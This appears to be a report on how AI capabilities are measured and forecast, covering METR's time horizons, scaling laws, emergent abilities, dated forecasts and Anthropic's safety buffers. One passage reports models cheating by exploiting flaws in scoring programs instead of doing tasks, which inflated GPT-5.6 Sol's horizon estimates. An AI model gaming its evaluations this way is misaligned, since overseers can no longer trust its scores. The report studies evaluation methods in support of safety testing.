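METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's values for the main models up to February 2026. The table shows these values and adds the next model's.

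| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months. Between o1 and Opus 4.6, it doubled about every 3.4 months.

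The trend depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the models. In January 2026, METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026), which raises the implied growth over a year from tenfold to 17-fold. Estimates for individual models also changed. METR had estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks, compared with the three hours in the table.

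These differences matter to a developer who assumes that a result will hold until the next round of tests. If the rounds are six months apart, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 between them with a seven-month doubling time, and roughly quadruples with an 89-day doubling time.

METR compared several shapes of trend in 2025 and found that steady exponential growth fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. It also rejects a curve that levels off, because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and without such a sign, small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. That is a good reason not to predict a particular ceiling, but there may still be one, and the case for extending the exponential trend is that it has held so far.

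### Running out of long tasks

Like other tests, the time horizon becomes unreliable once a model completes nearly every task. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR based its original estimates mostly on tasks that take people eight hours or less.

Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her colleagues might struggle to create similar tasks that could still measure the best models by the end of the year. Agents had already done some very well-specified jobs that would take people weeks or months, such as writing a web browser or a compiler. The results were imperfect but better than expected from the agents' measured horizons.

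The estimate for Opus 4.6 already had a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore have been real or due to chance. In March, METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20%, which is small compared with the width of that interval.

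Only 5 of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. If a tester estimated the horizon from those five alone, and success fell with task length as it did for Opus 4.5, solving three of them instead of two would quadruple the estimate. METR's fit uses all the tasks, so one result matters less than this, but there is little other evidence near the top of the range.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above that level were unreliable. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, recounts that enthusiasts on social media still asked whether AI was "taking off". The result showed that Mythos Preview could do more than earlier models but not how much more, so it provided almost no evidence about whether the trend had steepened.

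Cheating then became a larger source of uncertainty than the shortage of tasks. Models sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, so METR's reviewers check suspicious runs and rescore them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained a horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest is about 25 times the lowest, equal to more than a year of progress at the pace METR had measured.

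Every obvious way to score such a run has a problem. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the work honestly, which nobody observed. Leaving it out assumes that the model cheated on typical tasks, when it may have cheated mainly on those it couldn't otherwise solve. Testers could get better evidence by repairing the scoring program and running the task again.

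### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR replaced the chart with one based on harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents it alongside other tests of abilities that could speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new collection includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones.

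*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures are roughly what one would have expected from the old chart. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon rose from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September, doubling about every four months. But the two values come from different tasks, and the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain.

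Estimated lengths are hard to avoid for tasks this long. Four attempts at each of thirty 40-hour tasks would take 4,800 hours, about two and a half years of one specialist's time, and some attempts would fail. But the estimates are hard to check.

For extrapolation, the kind of error in METR's estimates of task length matters more than its size. If every estimate were twice the true length, every time horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be correct. If METR overestimated longer tasks by a larger factor, the doubling time would be wrong too. For example, if the estimate rose 12.6-fold for each tenfold increase in true length, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a true one of about four months.

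METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement, where no program can check the answer. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, says the main open question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work like this. Much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, which depends on being able to check answers.

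Every model has so far failed the first judgement task, so it can't yet measure progress. METR's researchers could compare the designs with each other or grade them on a finer scale, which might show improvement before any design became useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI will spread like an ordinary technology, welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

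### Human time as a measure of difficulty

The psychologist Gary Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks, but in *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) he argued that the chart rests on a flawed premise, that a problem's difficulty can be rated by how long an expert takes to solve it. One of METR's tasks, a payment-processing program with a 3,000-word specification, takes people 23 hours 37 minutes. They may spend much of that time working through special cases, which might be easy for a model.

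Nguyen and Fithian examined how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for models. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the successes and failures of 26 models, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. Human time was a good predictor overall on METR's software tasks, but the curve was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task was barely harder for a model than a two-minute one. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

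They checked their curve by fitting it without some families of tasks, then predicting the results on those tasks. It did better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's published margins of error. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

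The correction therefore changes the history of the trend more than its recent values. GPT-4's 4 minutes and o1's 40 minutes lie near opposite ends of the flat stretch, so the tenfold rise between them probably overstates how much models improved. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into time, and on a suitable scale these matched METR's chart almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's line may be a good record of general ability on these tasks, but its time units may be misleading in the middle of the range.

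The units also matter when extrapolating the trend. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relationship between task length and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks. If week-long and month-long tasks were about equally hard for models, the horizon could jump from a week to a month after a small improvement. If difficulty rose steeply instead, the horizon would stall while models kept improving at the same rate. A straight-line fit wouldn't reveal either pattern in advance.

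The relationship also does not hold equally well for other kinds of work. METR found that human time was only weakly related to models' success on questions about videos. In fields where it could apply the method, METR found similar exponential growth in horizons, but their lengths were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

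The human times may also be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong forum contributor ErnestScribbler, tests how much this matters. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes a task look too short if most people gave up on it. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

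One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, its measured human times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for quick tasks, and the time horizon would be growing faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler asks METR to release data on who attempted which task, which would settle the question.

### The 50% standard

Marcus also objected to judging a model by tasks it gets right only half the time, since few employers would keep a programmer who failed that often. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success and reports that they have grown at a similar rate. This holds over the long term, but the two horizons don't always rise together from one model to the next. Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as those of older models.

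Time horizons at stricter success rates are hard to measure. On the curve calculated earlier for Opus 4.5, success reaches 99% only for tasks that take a person about seven seconds. METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. For anyone who needs near-perfect reliability, METR's chart is therefore evidence about the direction of progress, and the actual job needs a separate test.

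The 50% standard suits dangerous capabilities better than ordinary work, because attackers can often retry. But the horizon doesn't show how much retrying would help. The Naptime results showed that this depends on whether a model keeps failing the same tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

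If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on each task in the mixed group, ten attempts would solve only about two thirds of all the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. Every run had the same result in 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. A tester concerned about persistent attackers should therefore report both the average success rate and the share of tasks that a model solves at least once.

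### Benchmark tasks and research work

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the tasks are too unlike real work for the chart to be much evidence about AI's effects. His list of differences comes largely from METR's own paper. Programs score every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, few require economical use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. METR accepts that these differences matter. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they performed substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

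Witkin's second complaint is that METR measured human times on a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR replies that it hired skilled professionals, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Those credentials show that the group was able, but not that it was typical. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that an unusual group would shift all the horizons without changing the trend much, unless the group differed between short and long tasks.

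A better test of realism is how models do on work that people actually need done. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares the charts with internal figures from Google and OpenAI. He finds that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. When he converted benchmark scores from Epoch's index into time horizons, the estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

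Part of the gap comes from how the two sides count time. METR times people who are new to the project and compares them to recent hires or freelancers. Someone who already knows the code can be much faster, up to ten times faster according to an estimate Naam cites. If the companies count in such experts' time, the gap could shrink to a factor of three or four, though Naam is right that it wouldn't close.

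The 80% standard also exaggerates the effect of failures unrelated to task length, such as those caused by unclear instructions or broken tools. If a model fails 15% of tasks for such reasons, it must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On Opus 4.5's curve, that would cut its 80% horizon from 27 minutes to about two and a half. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures and reports that his main conclusions hold under different allowances. But coping with unclear instructions is part of a researcher's job, so it would be wrong to excuse all such failures when asking whether AI could replace researchers.

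OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for two ranges of task length. METR's formula can turn these into rough horizons if the typical task in each range is near the middle, at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
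| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little more slowly than METR's, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. These estimates are crude, since each uses only two points and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. Still, they suggest how METR and Naam, who also found slow growth at 80%, could both be right about the pace. Models got much better at long tasks but kept failing some short ones, as they would if they failed a fixed share of tasks regardless of length.

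However, even at a 50% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's own research is about two hours, far below the work week in METR's update. OpenAI's figures are more relevant for judging how close AI is to automating research, because they come from research work.

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A company could therefore automate much of one activity while still needing people at almost every step of another, and a single time horizon would not show this difference.

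OpenAI's figures have weaknesses that METR's don't. The success rates and the human times are both estimates, and nobody chose the tasks to be comparable from month to month. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they asked agents to do as the models improved, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if researchers handed over harder problems, but overstates it if they learned which jobs agents do well and stopped assigning the others.

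OpenAI could find out by keeping a random sample of its past research tasks and giving the same tasks to each new model, as long as it kept the solutions out of the training data. Outsiders would need similar figures from other companies to know whether OpenAI is typical, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

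## Forecasting the scores of models not yet built

METR extends a line through the results of finished models. A developer can forecast more directly, because it decides how much computing power its next model will get and can train smaller versions first. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that OpenAI made this way before GPT-4 had finished training, one of the model's loss and one of its success on a coding test.

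Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token it is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and developers average this over many tokens. OpenAI fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

to small models that it had trained in the same way as GPT-4. C is the computing power used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer used. None of the small models had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss came out very close to it.

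Suppose three small models, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, have losses of 2.00, 1.80 and 1.64. The second drop, 0.16, is 80% of the first. If every later drop is also 80% of the one before, the loss approaches 1.00, and a model with 10,000 times the computing power of the third should reach 1.26. But if the third model's loss had been 1.65, the same calculation would give 1.34. An error of 0.01 in one small model's loss becomes an error of 0.08 in the forecast, so the method needs a quantity with very little noise, which is partly why OpenAI chose loss.

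The second forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Here the small models had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and the formula was

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed. This formula can turn a low score into a forecast of a high one. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and each thousandfold increase in computing power cuts −log(pass rate) to a third, the pass rate rises first to 22% and then to 60%.

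OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The formula also works only if every small model solves every problem at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. It therefore can't be used for tasks at which every existing model fails, which matter most for dangerous capabilities.

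The report also includes a trend that reversed on a task called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better than any of them. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

OpenAI planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before training later large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. It didn't publish GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, so outsiders could not repeat the forecasting calculation.

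### From loss to success

Loss is easier to predict than success at a task because it falls with each small improvement. If a model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 2%, its loss falls, even though it would still almost always choose another token. A test of success usually records only whether the final answer was right. Loss is also averaged over a huge number of tokens, while a test may have only a few hundred questions.

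However, nobody knows what level of loss lets a model find a security flaw. A developer therefore needs a second forecast that predicts success from loss, and researchers have disagreed for years about how accurate such forecasts can be.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of three-digit addition and similar arithmetic, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed the same jump, but only at 68 billion parameters and with about five times as much computing power.

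Another of their examples shows how easily people can misread a failure. Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance without a major change of architecture, using about eight times as much computing power as GPT-3.

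In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. The arithmetic is the same as for the 32-step attack on The Last Ones. If a task needs 20 correct steps, raising a model's accuracy per step from 80% to 95% raises its success rate on the whole task from about 1% to 36%, so gradual progress looks like a sudden rise.

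A small test makes the rise look even steeper. With 50 such tasks, a model that gets 80% of steps right will more likely than not complete none and score zero. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many emergent abilities disappear when researchers use larger samples or a measure that gives partial credit. According to Quanta Magazine, they showed that larger models got more digits right in addition problems, even when the complete answer was wrong.

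Wei and colleagues had already considered much of this. For six of their tasks, they found that loss on the correct answer fell even among small models whose scores were close to chance. They accepted that all-or-nothing scoring could hide gradual progress, but thought this was at best an incomplete explanation for sudden jumps, because scores also jumped on tasks with a single short answer, where there are no steps to give credit for. The falling loss also didn't let them predict when the score would start to rise.

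The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both accept that something often improves before the score does. For safety, the all-or-nothing score is usually the right one. An attacker who completes 19 of 20 steps may have achieved nothing, so the danger can rise suddenly even if the skill behind it grows smoothly.

Gradual improvement gives warning only if testers know the steps in a task and can score each one. Even then, a small error in the forecast for each step causes a large error in the forecast for the whole task. If a developer forecasts that the next model will get 95% of steps right on a 20-step task, the forecast success rate for the whole task is 36%. The actual rate will be 54% if the model gets 97% of steps right, and 23% if it gets 93% right.

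*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that some jumps remain under continuous measures. It reports that when researchers repeat the same training from different random starting points, these jumps show up as two separate clusters of results, with some models having the ability and others lacking it. The average over many runs may still rise smoothly with size, but a company trains its largest model once, so the best possible forecast in such a case is a probability that this model will have the ability.

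### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that results on multiple-choice questions are no easier to forecast than results on tasks with a chain of steps, even though the questions have no such chain. They traced the difficulty to the wrong answers listed alongside the right one. They studied five families of models on twelve well-known tests and calculated, for each question, how closely the models' results followed the computing power used to train them.

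On a test of school science, the probability that a model gave to the right answer, among everything it could write, had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of the questions. The right answer's share of the probability given to the answers on offer correlated that strongly for only 40% of the questions. Scoring each question as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. The other tests showed the same pattern.

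Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. The model chooses correctly if the three wrong answers get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them gets 0.5. A forecast of 0.4 for the right answer can therefore be exactly correct and still leave the score unknown.

Such variations don't necessarily cancel out, even over a large test. If the probability of the right answer is 0.4 on every question, the score could be 100% or zero, depending on how the rest is distributed. Larger models tend to give more probability to the wrong options as well as the right one, perhaps because they learn what a plausible answer looks like. The probability they give to the wrong options varies by several orders of magnitude among questions on which the right answer has the same probability. Partial-credit scoring, which Schaeffer had recommended a year earlier, helped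 little because it also depends on the wrong answers.

A developer could try to forecast the probability of every option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found some sign that this might work but didn't test it. The models they studied had at most 13 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so the exact figures may not apply to current models. Still, their findings suggest that scores on multiple-choice tests such as WMDP-Bio will be hard to forecast.

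### How often the curves fit

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how common predictable improvement is. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study, which had fitted curves of the form

y = a·exp(cx) + b

where x is a model's loss and y its score. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, followed such a curve closely. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or were too noisy to classify. These were mostly established tests that researchers use all the time.

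The 39% is the share of tasks whose results fit a curve after the fact, not the share that were forecast correctly. A curve that fits existing results well can still fail beyond their range. But some of the irregular tasks might look regular over a wider range of models. One study found no trend in scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because its models were too similar in loss, while a study with a wider range found one.

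Details of the experiment also changed the shape of the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used and highlighted three on which the trends differed. On a test of common sense, one group's scores rose cleanly as loss fell, while the other's didn't consistently rise or fall. The groups had used different model architectures and formats, and one had offered fewer answer choices.

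The choice of text for measuring loss also matters. Researchers compared models trained on two collections of web text and found that the first collection seemed to give better reading comprehension at the same loss when they measured loss on one kind of text, but the second seemed better when they measured it on computer code. A developer comparing models trained on different data can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test scores.

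*Small-Scale Experiments*, a 2026 paper on what small training runs can predict, gives a more hopeful account. It cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have about the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even when their size, architecture and training settings differ. This explains how OpenAI could forecast GPT-4 from models trained in the same way. But the method is limited, because companies rarely keep the data fixed from one generation to the next, and loss measured on ordinary text does not capture the gains from later reinforcement learning.

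Averages over many tests are easier to forecast than single tests because irregularities in different tasks partly cancel out. But an average can hide the one ability a safety team cares about, as with Epoch's index.

### Forecasting from other models' scores

Few researchers outside the large companies can afford to train a series of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses 77 public models from 21 families. Some families gain more ability than others from the same computing power, so a single curve of scores against computing power fits them badly. The paper therefore replaces computing power with the models' results on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

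They used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding a second that emphasised mathematics and code and a third that mainly reflected programming raised this to about 97%. For a harder task, they fitted

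log(p / (1 − p)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

where p is the success rate and S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's values on the three combinations. Within a family, each S rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power.

A simplified version with one ability shows how weak models can predict strong ones. Suppose models at S = 0 score 5% on a task and models at S = 0.5 score 12%. The formula then predicts 70% at S = 2. If the second score were 10% instead, the prediction would be 51%. Because a two-point change in a weak models' score shifts the forecast by 19 points, the method needs many models close to where scores begin to rise. There are far more of these among public models than in any one company's series.

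Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 models trained with no more computing power than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the results of 30 larger ones. They included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the computing limit to a quarter of that level because too many of the 47 models could already do the arithmetic. The forecasts were accurate even when most of the models used for fitting scored only slightly above chance, and they were much better than forecasts based on computing power alone. With so many models, the apparent jumps in scores turned out to be steep but smooth curves.

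The method also predicted, from the results of weaker models alone, how well GPT-4 would do as an agent on two collections of multi-step tasks. This is encouraging for safety testing, since agent tests cost far more than ordinary ones. But the predictions were tested only on GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one collection and on GPT-4 alone for the other, and two or three good predictions are weak evidence that the method is reliable.

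Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and promised to test them on new models after four months. This was a better check, since they couldn't adjust the published formulas to fit the new results. By September they had 20 new models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the formulas predicted scores on the four "emergent" tasks well.

These forecasts still start from the new model's own scores on ordinary tests, so someone has to train and test the model first. A developer could use them partway through training, running cheap tests on an early version to decide whether to pay for an expensive test. To forecast the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet, someone also has to predict its general ability.

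### Adding a date

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) added that step in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used release dates to predict the general ability of the best models, then used that ability to predict the score on a particular test. They tried two measures of general ability: the first of Ruan's combinations and the rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

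To compare methods, they sorted 38 models by release date, fitted each method to the earlier models, and predicted how the best of the later ones would score on six tests. The table gives each method's typical error in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from computing power | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
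| Combined test score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted scores better than computing power did when the forecast used an intermediate measure, probably because release date also reflects improvements in methods. Pimpale and colleagues chose the Arena rating for their forecasts because almost every leading model had one. Some of their checks covered a period of only two months, so the errors are weak evidence of how accurate a forecast for the following year would be.

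In February 2025 they forecast January 2026 results on three agent tests: SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from software projects; Cybench, the hacking test that Epoch's index also uses; and RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research. For the first two they gave a low forecast, which assumed their own simple harness, and a high one, which also used the best public leaderboard results.

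Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems with the simple harness and 62% with the best public one, so the low forecast for January 2026 was 54% and the high one 87%. In the high forecast, models reach 90% around March 2026 (95% interval October 2025 to September 2027), nearly two years earlier than in the low forecast. The two forecasts for Cybench were much closer, at 55% and 66%, probably because few people had yet tried to improve harnesses for it.

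The forecast for RE-Bench was a score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert. Models were expected to reach 1 around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. That interval of almost eight years fairly reflects the uncertainty of a forecast based on eight data points, but it gives a safety team very little to plan with.

They warned that all these figures might be too low, since nearly all their models came from before the spread of reasoning models. On SWE-bench Verified, the high forecast was six points too high. The best score at the start of 2026 was the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The error was smaller than the method's typical error in the earlier checks, so the forecast was good by that standard.

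Flaws in the test may explain part of that miss. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the test's 500 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. If the checks rejected every correct solution to those problems, which make up about 16% of the test, a model could legitimately score at most about 84%. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed that scores could rise to 100%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would push scores up. Because these errors push scores in opposite directions, a score of 81% is hard to interpret, and so is the accuracy of a forecast that came close to it.

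### How dated forecasts turned out

Other forecasts combined people's judgement with trends. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests), asked its panels in the spring about the longest 80% horizon. It also asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming.

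| Forecast | Median | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best harness, January 2026 (Pimpale and colleagues) | 87% | 80.9% |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra) | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (the Institute's experts) | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (the Institute's experts) | 14% | 33% |

Cotra explained her reasoning in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, published in March. When she made the forecast, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record, at about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours.

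Only weeks later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra gave that noisy figure less weight than the results on individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably. Cotra concluded that 24 hours was much too low a forecast for the end of the year and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by then.

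By November, METR put the time horizon of the best models at about a work week, based on its new tasks. If that means 40 hours, the horizon was 1.7 times her January median and at the top of her original range. It would still have to grow two and a half times to reach her March figure. Her correction may therefore prove further off than her original forecast, though the year is not over and the new tasks differ from the old ones.

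Most of the error in the January forecast came from the trend it assumed. Going from 5 hours to 24 by December requires a doubling about every six months, but reaching 40 by September, when GPT-6 Astra came out, requires one about every three months. Noise in METR's measure made it hard to tell in March how large that error was.

The Institute's forecast of the 80% horizon went wrong because it started from a record that was soon out of date. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the record at the time of the survey as 1.5 hours, so the experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours implied 2.3-fold growth by December. Superforecasters (3.5 hours) and the public (3 hours) gave similar answers. METR had measured 3.1 hours by May. The same growth from 3.1 hours would have given an expert forecast of about 7 hours. A survey takes weeks to run and publish, and the record can double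 in that time.

The panels' longer forecasts differ more fundamentally from the trend. The median expert gave even odds that models would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. Eight hours is about 1.2 doublings from 3.4 hours, which would take about five months if the doubling time stayed at four months. Medians for separate questions don't have to be consistent, since different people can be in the middle each time, but the experts still seem to have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. They could be right, but nothing in METR's results so far suggests such a slowdown.

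The forecast for competitive programming missed by more, and the trend is the most likely reason. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* compares the experts' forecast of 14% with the 33% that models reached. The difference is 1.1 units on the log-odds scale of item response theory. For a test whose slope is 0.1 per point on Epoch's index, that equals 11 index points, or about nine months of progress. Models may also have improved unusually fast at competitive programming because its answers are easy to check.

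Three of these four forecasts were too low or look likely to be, and the UK AI Security Institute also underestimated progress when it expected that no model would solve Zero Energy in 2026. This doesn't show that forecasters always underestimate AI, because people write about forecasts that fail badly and rarely about those that come true. Cotra, for example, revisited hers ten months early because it already looked wrong. The errors also aren't independent, since a single speed-up in progress would make every forecast based on the older trend too low.

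A broader set of forecasts had a more mixed record. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, describes a survey in which people predicted several results for 2025. Scores on Cybench rose faster than the combined forecast, but some well-informed forecasters expected more progress on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench than there was. Public concern about AI also rose more slowly than the group had predicted.

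A single miss doesn't show that a forecaster was overconfident. Cotra's range was meant to contain the result 60% of the time, so one result in five should be above its upper end. To judge whether such ranges are well calibrated, someone has to collect many of them before the results are known, then score them all. For dangerous capabilities, that would mean recording a forecast for every test a developer plans to run on its next model, including the tests on which current models score zero.

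## Warning before a threshold: safety buffers and the speed of AI research at Anthropic

A developer that can't forecast its next model's score exactly can set its alarm well below the level of capability it considers dangerous, so that it has time to add safeguards before a later model reaches that level. The gap between the two levels is the safety buffer. The alarm usually depends on a precursor capability. For automated AI research, this might be the ability to do a few days' work reliably, which should appear well before the ability to run a whole research programme.

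According to Barnett and Thiergart, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's first safety frameworks explicitly discussed a safety buffer, while OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's implicitly depend on one.

### How large a buffer has to be

Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods, and at least every three months. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the level of effective compute at which a test would raise an alarm and the level at which a model would be dangerous. Because the buffer was larger than the fourfold testing interval, at least one test would fall within it. In the worst case, a model would pass the alarm level just after a test. The next test would come at four times that level, leaving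 a further 1.5-fold increase before the model became dangerous. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, Anthropic would then have about two months to add safeguards.

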